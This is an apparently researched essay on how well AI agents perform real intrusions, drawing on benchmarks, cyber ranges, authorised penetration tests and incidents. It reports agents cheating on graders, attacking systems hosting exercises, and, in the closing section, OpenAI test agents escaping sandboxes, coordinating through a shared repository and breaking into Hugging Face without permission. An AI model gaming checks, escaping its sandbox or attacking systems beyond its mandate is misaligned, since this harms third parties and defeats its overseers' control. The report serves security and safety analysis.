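Agents trained on a real intrusion skill can also begin to learn their particular training environments instead of the general skill. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on privilege escalation in automatically generated Linux environments. The simplest reward raised success on unseen environments from 76% to 88%. As training continued, that success rate fell under every reward the researchers tried, while success in the training environments stayed high, so training scores alone would not have revealed the decline.

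A model can repeat an exploit even when its weights don't change. In one of the game experiments, Roth, Samanta and colleagues had three models play ten rounds of Wordle with a memory of earlier rounds. Once a model had opened the answer file, it almost always opened it again in later rounds. Counting exploits over many rounds would greatly overstate such a model's resourcefulness, because it had made only one discovery.

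### Ability and restraint

A low rate of cheating is just as hard to interpret, because an agent may notice a way to cheat and not use it. The clearest evidence comes from *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026), which in August 2026 added a folder to each of 89 command-line tasks. The folder contained the reference solution, the tests and a note explaining what they were. Five models then did the tasks under instructions that ranged from no warning to an explicit ban on reading the folder. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent used the solution or the tests.

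| Model | No warning | Told to avoid a possible vulnerability | Told to avoid a possible information leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

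Every model could open the folder in every column, so Claude Opus 5's fall from 30.7% to zero was entirely due to restraint. A researcher who saw only the last column would learn nothing about its ability. Restraint also depended on the instruction's wording. In one run under the strictest instruction, GLM-5.2 reasoned that it had been forbidden to read the files but not to run them.

The first column may overstate how much the models meant to cheat. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. It may have thought the folder held ordinary project files that it was free to use.

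Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models on two other benchmarks. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating, and the models cheated on between 78% and 100% of the tasks. In EvilGenie, another set of coding tasks, they cheated on at most 2%. GLM-5.2 used the planted folder more than the other three but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. Since the models were the same, the gap between the two benchmarks must come from the tasks and instructions.

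Asking models to cheat removes some of their restraint, but not necessarily all of it. When Bercovich and colleagues told agents to look for ways around the grader, Claude Opus 4.6 still solved the task honestly in 42% of runs, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In those runs, Claude may have failed to find an exploit, or it may have been disposed to solve the task honestly.

The same ambiguity affects the results of hardening, which means closing the openings that agents exploit. Thaman restricted file access, protected the grader, varied the intermediate results and checked each step of the work. Together these measures cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks the agents completed correctly barely fell, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Most of the cheating evidently relied on openings that a careful developer could close. But the agents may never have seriously tested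 the new defences, because they could still earn the score by doing the tasks honestly.

A better test of ability is to have agents attack the hardened grader on purpose. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a procedure in which one agent looks for exploits and another repairs the grader after each successful attack. On KernelBench, a set of tasks about writing fast code for graphics chips, defences built against a weaker model cut the rate of successful cheating from 76% to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to zero for Claude Opus 4.7. On Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the same approach reduced Gemini's rate only from 39% to 17%. KernelBench's tasks are much alike, so a repair to one grader probably protects many others, whereas command-line tasks can involve almost any software and may each need their own defences.

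## Evidence from simulated attacks

When an agent fails to cheat in a grading sandbox, it may have lacked the skill or may have held back. Security exercises remove much of that doubt because the agent is told to attack. They also include more of the steps of an intrusion than the dates task does. But a successful attack harms nobody and a failed one usually has no consequences for the attacker, so these exercises fall somewhere between a grading sandbox and the dental company.

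### Turning a known flaw into a working attack

Many software flaws only crash a program. Turning such a crash into control of the computer is hard even for specialists. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measures this skill using 898 real flaws: 520 from ordinary programs and code libraries, 185 from V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript), and 193 from the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system).

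For each task, the agent gets the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It attacks a running copy of the program on a separate machine and can reset that copy at any time. The flag is in a place the agent can read only by running code with permissions it should not have. To succeed, the agent must submit the flag, and a second agent, acting as judge, must confirm from the record of the attack that it used the assigned flaw, not an easier one or an already published exploit. Wang and colleagues compared two such judges with human experts on 58 attacks. One agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56.

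Wang and colleagues first switched off common defences, such as shuffling where a program keeps its data in memory, and gave each model one two-hour attempt at each task. They then switched the defences on and reran each model only on the tasks it had solved.

| Model | Got the flag by any route | Used the assigned flaw | Used the assigned flaw with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
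| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 got 90 flags without using the assigned flaw, and Mythos Preview got 69. These attempts failed under ExploitGym's rules, but they may be stronger evidence about real systems than the official successes, because the agent had to find a flaw for itself. Usually it came across a more useful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one. More rarely, it decided that the assigned flaw would not lead to an exploit and looked for a different one. The models may have remembered some of these flaws from training rather than discovered them, since the programs are old versions.

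The defences cut Mythos Preview's successes by about 70% and GPT-5.5's by more than 80%. Part of that drop would probably have happened anyway, because an agent that solves a hard task once can fail it the next time. The defences are also fixed obstacles. In the earlier calculation, they lower p, the chance that a try succeeds, but d stays at zero because nobody is watching.

The time limit makes the scores understate what the best models can do. When Wang and colleagues extended it to six hours, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 had made nearly all its progress in the first 30 minutes. Models also sometimes held back even when assigned to attack. GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks on safety grounds, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after judging that the flaw could not be exploited. They may sometimes have been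 right, because some tasks have no known working solution. OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym's unsolved tasks when the July attack on Hugging Face began. Later models do better, and Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on ExploitGym.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A working exploit gets an intruder into one program. AISI built its cyber ranges to test whether agents can carry out many such steps in sequence. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. An attempt that uses the full 100 million tokens costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on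 Cyber?*.

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. It has only seven steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, but the first strong models to try it got stuck on the ordinary office systems that an attacker must get through to reach the controls. Their failures are therefore weak evidence about whether they could attack the controls.

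In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, but AISI later put the figure at 3. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

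By July, an early version of Claude Opus 5 had finished The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts, according to *It was in the system card*, onyxdigital's blog post about Anthropic's published test results. AISI also tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 that month with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

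Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. The rise from 3 to 6 could easily be luck, and even the rise from 3 to 8 isn't conclusive. The average number of steps is better evidence of progress because it also includes the attempts that fell short.

A small gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase how often an agent finishes all 32. If the steps were independent and equally hard, an agent that finished 30% of the time would succeed at 96.3% of steps, since 0.963^32 is about 0.3. To finish 80% of the time, it would need to succeed at 99.3%, which means about a fifth as many failures per step. But the steps vary in difficulty. The open model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. If a few difficult steps cause most of the failures, a model that learns to pass one of them could suddenly go from rarely finishing to usually finishing.

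AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in V8. The leading models exploited an average of 20 flaws far enough to run their own code, while Kimi K3 did so with none. Yet it took over the simulated company in The Last Ones once. The range evidently doesn't require exploits as difficult as those for a modern browser, and breaking into many real companies may not either.

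Even with a success rate of one in ten, an attacker who could make 20 attempts on an undefended network would have about an 88% chance of getting through at least once.

### The attacker's advantages

In The Last Ones, the agent starts inside the network, faces no defenders or defensive software, and loses nothing by setting off an alert. CAISI adds that the range contains an intentional attack path. An agent that knows it is in such an exercise can safely assume that there is a way through, so it always makes sense to keep looking. The dental company may have no way through that the agent could ever find. Two OpenAI models later took over Zero Energy, a better protected range with no planted route, and that result is stronger evidence than a success on The Last Ones.

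Cyber range exercises are graded tasks, and agents cheat in them as they do in other graded tasks. AISI has found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues discounted one of their best results, in which a team of agents captured 19 of 27 flags on a commercial practice network, because the agents had looked up published solutions and captured only 14 of the flags without cheating. In other runs, attacking agents that could make no progress attacked the systems hosting the exercise until the researchers explicitly prohibited it. AISI's July incident also occurred during a range exercise with open access to the internet.

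### Ranges with live defenders

AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. By late October, it had announced no results from such a range on its blog. Zero Energy, which came later, had no staff to respond. The most detailed numbers come instead from Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues.

In one set of tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had an hour to attack each of two simulated networks. The researchers varied the number and placement of the AI defenders it faced.

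| Defence | Flags captured, 6-machine network | Flags captured, 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One defender on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One defender controlling all machines | 0 | 0 |

A defender confined to one machine achieved little, because the attacker went through another machine with the same flaw. Defenders that covered the whole network stopped the attack completely, and the cheapest did so on the larger network for $1.31 in model use. But on that network they succeeded by blocking so much traffic that nobody could reach any of the servers. At the dental company, the same measure would also stop patients from booking.

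The comparisons described earlier, from the larger military and company networks, are less well controlled than they look. On the military network, the unopposed attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take everything. It took three machines in its first session, which lasted about four hours, and eight in its second, which lasted more than eleven. The attacker facing a defender took none, but its session lasted less than seven hours, and a shorter attack would have taken fewer machines even with nobody defending.

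A run with a smaller, weaker model as the defender supports the same conclusion. The model put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of on the firewalls it was supposed to protect, and watched the wrong part of the network. The attacker still took nothing in more than four and a half hours, mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated logins.

The run with the stronger defender provides better evidence. The defender had half an hour to prepare, noticed the attacker 32 minutes after the attack began, and had shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker kept trying to get back in for about six hours and failed. This is close to the case in the earlier calculation where detection ends the attack.

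On the company network, the attacker took six machines when facing an AI defender. Without a defender, it took 11 in one session and six in another, where crashing workstations hindered it. The difference in time was clearer. The defended attack took a little over 12 hours instead of about four, mostly because the defender had replaced passwords that the attacker would otherwise have used. The attack eventually succeeded because the defender had left its own monitoring tools badly protected. Each combination of network and defender was run only once, so these results show that an AI defender can delay or stop a capable attacker, but not how often it would.

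### Defending without closing the service

An earlier study by some of the same researchers did penalise defenders for shutting services down. In October 2025, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran 23 attack-and-defence matches of 15 minutes each (*Cybersecurity AI*, 2025). Two teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each had one agent to attack the other's machine and another to protect its own. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a much weaker model than today's. Teams earned up to 300 points for capturing flags and up to 200 for keeping their own services available, so a defender that broke its machine lost points.

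The 23 matches gave 46 results for attack and 46 for defence. Attackers got into the opposing machine in 28.3% of cases, and defenders repaired at least one flaw in 54.3%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. When Balassone and colleagues also required defenders to keep the service fully available, the defenders' success rate fell to 23.9%, and it fell to 15.2% when they further required that no intruder got in. Neither of these lower rates differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

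Balassone and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that AI favours attackers. The evidence is weak because a real difference could easily go undetected in 46 results, and because the rates measure different achievements. Getting into a machine is only the start of an attack, and only one team in the contest gained full control of its opponent's machine. Under the strictest measure, a defence also counts as successful when the attacker was merely incompetent. Twelve of the 23 matches were draws, most often because neither side captured anything.

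The effect of the availability condition is more convincing because it comes from comparing defenders with other defenders. Requiring them to keep the service running cut their success rate by more than half. A defender that may disconnect anything suspicious can push d, its chance of stopping the attacker after each failed try, close to 1. The dental company can't disconnect everything suspicious, because receptionists sometimes mistype their passwords and locking them out delays patients. Defended ranges without an availability requirement will tend to make attackers look weaker than they would be against a working business.

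### Stages measured and left out

ExploitGym tests how well an agent can exploit a flaw and, in the Linux tasks, widen its access, two of the intrusion stages compared earlier. The flags agents captured by unintended routes also give some idea of how well they find flaws. The ranges add exploration and lateral movement, and can also test how an agent gains an identity. In the best attack on the undefended company network, Claude Opus 4.6 got from the outer firewall to the central account system without exploiting any software flaw. It used default or reused passwords and ordinary administrative tools, methods an agent would be unlikely to learn by editing tests.

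Staying unnoticed is the largest gap, and progress there may have been slower. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on separate skills in September 2026. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its evasion score was 52%, compared with 51% for the older model. If that pattern holds, scores on undefended ranges could keep rising while an agent's chances against an alert security team improve much less.

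Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but GPT-6 Astra took over AISI's hardened Zero Energy network. Irregular and AISI evidently mean different things by "hardened", and neither result shows whether the dental company is more like Irregular's target or AISI's network.

Ranges provide little evidence about whether an agent can keep access for weeks, since each attempt lasts only hours or days. They also lack people to deceive. On the military network, one attacker sent 21 phishing emails, presumably to mailboxes nobody read. Because the score is usually a count of flags or captured machines, an agent that wrecks a server on the way to its target can score as high as one that leaves it running.

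## Evidence from authorised tests on real infrastructure

Any way into the dental company's network is there by accident, because nobody designed the network as an exercise. Agents have attacked real systems of this kind in penetration tests, in which the owner lets somebody try to break in and then fixes whatever they find.

### Agents against professionals

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) reports a test of ten security professionals and several AI agents on a large university's computer science networks, which connect about 8,000 machines. The professionals received $2,000 each, started with a student's account and worked for about ten hours. The strongest agents used ARTEMIS, a scaffold built for the study, in which a supervising model assigns work to other agents and a checking module tries to reproduce each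 finding before submitting it. Lin and colleagues ran ARTEMIS once with GPT-5 and once with a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and scored the first ten hours of each run.

Each finding earned points for severity, from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical flaw, plus points for technical complexity. The complexity score depended on how hard the flaw was to detect (D) and to exploit (E). An entrant who exploited the flaw got D + E, while one who only confirmed that it existed got D − 0.2E. If D and E were both 5, a critical flaw would earn 18 points when exploited and 12 when only confirmed.

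The table shows some of the 15 entrants that scored. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and CyAgent is a simpler research scaffold.

| Entrant | Findings submitted | Valid | Severity | Complexity | Total | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 | 7 |
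| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 | 11 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 | 13 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 | 15 |

The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. That result doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, since it also came second on severity alone, and third on complexity alone and on the number of valid findings alone. It cost $59 an hour to run, almost the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. The GPT-5 version cost $18 an hour, but five of its 11 findings were false, compared with two of the 71 that the ten professionals submitted between them.

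Sandbox scores can miss differences between scaffolds that matter in real attacks. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, the same model scored 53.2 with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent, which stopped in under two hours and mostly reported what a routine scan would find. Capture-the-flag tasks are too short to test whether a scaffold can keep an agent working sensibly for ten hours across thousands of machines. Each combination of model and scaffold ran only once on the university network, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

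Three other scaffolds found nothing. One got stuck while exploring the network. The other two, including Anthropic's Claude Code, refused the task, although the same models carried it out inside ARTEMIS. The two refusals are therefore evidence about the models' propensity rather than their capability.

ARTEMIS also missed flaws that the professionals found. Lin and colleagues chose four of these and gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying detail. It found all four at least once, but needed the most detailed hint to find one in a login page. It evidently had more trouble recognising a weakness than exploiting one. ARTEMIS also tended to report a flaw and move on, whereas the best professionals used the flaws they found to get further into the network. At the dental company, an intruder with that habit might get into a reception computer and never reach the patient database.

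Some of ARTEMIS's misses occurred because it could not properly operate software that needed a mouse. Most of the professionals, for example, took over a Windows machine through a remote console that they operated with a mouse. ARTEMIS's reliance on typed commands did help it break into an old server that the professionals had abandoned because their browsers would not load the login page.

The university scanned its machines for flaws every month and had strict rules on updating them, yet every professional found at least one critical flaw that gave administrator or system access. A real network can evidently contain openings as serious as those in a practice one. But the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so d, the chance that defenders stop the attacker after a failed try, was close to zero. The agents also used much weaker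 models than those available now.

### AISI's attack on its own cloud

In July 2026, AISI reported a test that involved newer models and the production detection systems. Over two weeks, its staff used a range of leading models to attack the staging copy of its research platform. The copy was separate from the real platform and held no real data, but AISI says the flaws they found applied equally to both. The platform also resembles the supporting infrastructure on which grading sandboxes run, because many researchers share it.

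The agents started with an ordinary researcher's command-line access to a virtual machine. Their goals were to gain higher permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. AISI tried three methods. The simplest was to give a commercial coding agent the private source code and ask for a security review. Another was to let an agent work on its own against the running copy, with instructions to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read. In the third, which took the most staff time to get started, a security researcher steered the model, approved each action before it ran and followed the best leads by hand while the model kept exploring.

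Both methods that involved the running system found the same obscure mistake in how the platform isolated its users from one another. That mistake led to the five-step chain described earlier, which required no action from the victims. Model use for the whole project cost less than £1,000. Every model found something worth fixing, but only the most capable combined flaws into a longer attack.

This is better evidence of skill than most successes on a cyber range, because nobody at AISI knew the chain existed. The agent also had to find its own way past settings that competent engineers had chosen for real work, although it did not have to get into the platform first.

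The evidence on detection is less clear. The staging copy had the same detection systems as the production platform. Only the more advanced of the two alerting systems, which scans the cloud environment and runs a small sensor on each machine, raised alerts. It flagged some unexpected network traffic and the attempts, mentioned earlier, to take on credentials. AISI doesn't report whether those alerts came before the agent reached the data, or whether anyone on duty would have acted on them. The copy also presumably had few ordinary users, so odd behaviour should stand out more there than it would among hundreds of people doing their jobs.

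### Whether seeing the code helps

An agent in a grading sandbox can often read the program that checks its work, as the agent in Thaman's accuracy task did, but an intruder usually can't read the dental company's code. If agents depended heavily on reading code, their success in sandboxes would be a poor guide to what they could do against production systems.

AISI's exercise only partly supports this worry. Source-code review, which gave the noisy results described earlier, was the easiest method to set up but took the most staff time, because only experienced engineers could identify the important warnings. However, the exercise doesn't isolate the effect of visible code, because the reviewing agent could read but not act. Its weaker results mainly show how much an agent gains from trying things out.

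Severity ratings made from code alone have also proved unreliable elsewhere. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to scan 281 open-source projects and collected 23,019 possible flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). Outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or about 91%, though the reviewed flaws were probably among the more promising ones. But of eight flaws that the model rated critical and that later received independent scores, only one kept the rating. Two of the downgraded flaws could be exploited only by an attacker who already had a privileged credential. Whether outsiders can get such a credential depends on how a company runs the software, which the code doesn't show.

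UK government teams met the same difficulty on a larger scale. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a case study from June 2026, describes a month of weekly sessions in which staff from nine organisations scanned the government's public code with leading models. They identified 407 weaknesses for £13,000 of model use, about £32 each. One critical flaw would have let an outsider run code on a government project's build system by posting a comment. Other weaknesses were harmless because a separate control already covered them, and the case study doesn't give a count of either kind. Models produced possible findings far faster than people could check them. The strongest results came from giving models narrow tasks within a structured process. One team had a series of agents challenge each other's conclusions before a person checked the findings. One of these agents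 lowered the severity of a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place.

The government case study is good evidence that public code gives attackers plenty of leads. The agents reviewed code and did not attack live services, so the study isn't evidence that they broke into nine organisations. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

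Knowing where to look may help an intruder more than having the code. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes an experiment by the security company AISLE, which gave eight models the piece of code containing a flaw that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. All eight spotted the flaw, including a small model that is very cheap to run. But AISLE had already picked out the relevant code, which an intruder would first have to find among perhaps a million lines. The models were also easily fooled by code that only looked dangerous. Of 13 Anthropic models tested on one harmless example, only Claude Opus 4.6 clearly recognised it as safe.

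*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) measured separately how well five open-source agents could find and exploit 50 flaws in practice websites. Given an accurate description of the flaw, the agents exploited up to 90%. When they had to explore the sites themselves, they found only about half. If the flaws they found were no easier to exploit than the ones they missed, they would have exploited about 45% unaided. Lin and colleagues saw a similar result when they gave ARTEMIS hints.

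An agent does best when it can both read and run the code. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, tried Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model wrote code to trigger a suspected flaw, ran it, read the error if it failed and tried again. Other leading models were given the same code and found many of the same flaws, but they usually stopped before turning them into a working attack.

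None of these tests had the same agent attack the same live target with and without its code. The best interpretation is that code makes possible flaws easier to find, but the agent still needs the running system to learn which ones work, and an intruder has that by definition. Keeping code private therefore probably slows an agent down without stopping it. ARTEMIS attacked the university over the network and still beat most of the professionals. The dental company's private code may also matter less than the software the company buys.

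### Cathedral and Anthropic

Cathedral, a security start-up founded by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, disclosed on 26 October 2026 that its agents had found paths into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral was working under a programme that allows outsiders to test Anthropic's systems and report what they find. The agents exploited flaws in outside suppliers' commercial software for sales, personnel and IT work, and reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and staff messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

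Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. Anthropic says the agents never reached customers' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights.

The companies disagree about almost everything else. In its draft report, Cathedral presents the entry as proof that American defences lag far behind what attackers can now do. Anthropic replies that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security, broke the programme's rules and failed to disclose everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Both have money at stake, since Cathedral sells AI security tools to governments and companies, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

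Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the software company Cognition, read the draft at the Washington Post's invitation and gave a more neutral judgement. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the newspaper's report, Stamos thought the researchers had found a serious problem. He said the risk from connected outside software is hard for every company to manage, but thought Anthropic could have managed it better.

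The 12-hour figure may leave out earlier work by Cathedral. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, reports Anthropic's claim that the startup first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, human researchers made those failed attempts and the agents succeeded afterwards. If so, the agents did something the people could not, though the people may have learned enough in those days to point the agents at an easier target. Without a full record of who chose the target and who ran each step, outsiders can't tell how much of the work the agents did alone.

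Anthropic's own software apparently withstood the attacks, which suggests that the agents, or the people directing them, took the easiest route. An agent that edits a test file instead of repairing a program also takes the easiest route. At the dental company, that route might be a payroll service that nobody thinks of as part of the booking system.

The case also shows the limits of detection. Anthropic says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the agents' access the same day. In the earlier calculation, detection stopped the intruder before it succeeded, but here the agents had already read confidential records by the time Anthropic shut them out. Anthropic also switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed that they had repaired it, which a company with only one booking system could hardly do.

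### What permission changes

These tests use real systems or close copies, but having permission changes the attack. One difference that helps the agents is that testers often supply the first foothold, as both AISI and Lin and colleagues did. Specialists call this an assumed breach, and *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes an autonomous system built for such tests on company networks. The assumption is reasonable, since real intruders often buy or steal an account. But these tests provide no evidence about whether an agent could have obtained the account on its own.

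Other test conditions hold the agents back. On the university network, Lin and colleagues prohibited phishing, locking people out of their accounts, anything that might interrupt a service, and any contact with outside suppliers or cloud providers. A researcher watched every session and could end it at once. A criminal's agent would face none of these limits, and the ban on outside suppliers ruled out the route that worked against Anthropic. An agent that scores badly under such rules might do much better without them, though it would also cause more disruption and so attract more attention.

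The rules make it hard to learn how often agents would do damage by accident. Lin and colleagues saw no unsafe or out-of-scope action in their runs, but the agents had explicit instructions and a person ready to stop them. None of them was in an unwatched system where it had to choose between a harmful shortcut and failure.

The organisations that volunteer for tests are also not a random sample from which to estimate an agent's chance of success against an ordinary business. AISI and Cloudflare have skilled security staff, so if agents find a flaw in their systems, a small booking company probably has worse ones. But organisations that invite testers expect to find something, and they may offer the systems they already worry about.

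Selective publication can also make agents look more successful than they are. Suppose that agents succeed in 20% of authorised tests, and that testers publish 90% of the successes but only 10% of the failures. Out of 100 tests, readers would hear of 18 successes and 8 failures, an apparent success rate of 69%. These numbers are invented, but security companies do have an incentive to publish selectively, because they gain little from announcing that their agents found nothing. Lin and colleagues are less open to this criticism because they reported the scaffolds that scored zero. Some system owners can't publish much even if they want to. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*, reported that tests of Mythos had exposed flaws in secret government systems, where outsiders are unlikely ever to learn how many attempts failed.

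## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, without permission. Unlike on the university network, no researcher was standing by to end the session. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark of real software flaws, and they attacked Hugging Face to get a better score. In the same few days, they also tried to defeat ExploitGym's grader, using the same abilities for the same purpose.

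*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, so it had removed the filters that block dangerous requests in its products. The agents also ran without the products' standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions, and OpenAI has since found that such attacks are far rarer with its production scaffold. The incident is therefore better evidence of the models' capabilities than of how they would behave for OpenAI's customers.

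### From the package repository to the internet

The escape route was the internal package repository that OpenAI's sandboxes shared. Agents in training had begun misusing it two months earlier. On 8 May, one of them needed files from the web to complete a spreadsheet but could not reach them. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to make the repository fetch the files, but failed and left a stray file behind. On 12 May, another agent was missing a different file and left a note in the repository asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, using the repository as a message board. They could do this with the shared credential OpenAI had given them, without exploiting a software flaw.

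By 26 May, agents had found a flaw in the repository that let them reach the internet. On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym exploited a different flaw and became administrators of the repository. They kept that control until 4 July, when the volume of their activity made the repository unavailable. OpenAI built a new copy, withdrew the shared credential and blocked the routes the agents had used. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the new copy went into service.

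These agents found zero-days in a commercial product, and found more after OpenAI closed the earlier ones. This is much stronger evidence of skill than editing an unlocked test file. But the takeover on 26 June came seven weeks after the failed attempt on 8 May, and an unknown number of agents probed the repository in between.

On 9 July, two agents also broke out of the sandbox software, separately gaining full control of the virtual machine around their containers. One of them then tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through the repository instead.

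### From leaked credentials to administrator access

Also on 9 July, agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left publicly accessible without a login. They used it as a base outside OpenAI's network. Modal's own platform was unaffected.

The next day, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they worked, and posted them for other agents. The credentials let agents upload datasets like any other user. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that caused Hugging Face's software to return private files from its own server, including credentials for production systems. At 16:07 UTC that day, agents ran their own commands on a Hugging Face production system for the first time.

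The agents installed a program that let them control the system remotely, spread it to other systems and collected credentials. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they took 4 hours and 53 minutes to get from their first foothold to full control of the underlying machines. OpenAI says they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in under 13 hours. They eventually ran code on 41 production workers, downloaded four private code repositories and used a stolen credential to join Hugging Face's private network.

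The agents had now carried out most of the stages that ordinary grading sandboxes lack, on a network that nobody had designed as an exercise. They did little to deceive people, partly because some of them held back. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset from an account it had found. It asked the other agents for consent and dropped the idea when one objected that this would be social engineering. A different agent had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to use it for either, though it continued the attack.

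The two companies describe the difficulty of the target differently. OpenAI writes that its agents defeated hardened production environments. Hugging Face concludes that attacks at machine speed make ordinary weaknesses more damaging (quoted in Willison, 2026, a post also titled *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*). Hugging Face's description seems to fit how the agents got in better, since leaked credentials and software that trusts uploaded files are common problems. OpenAI's description better fits its own package repository, where the agents had to find previously unknown flaws.

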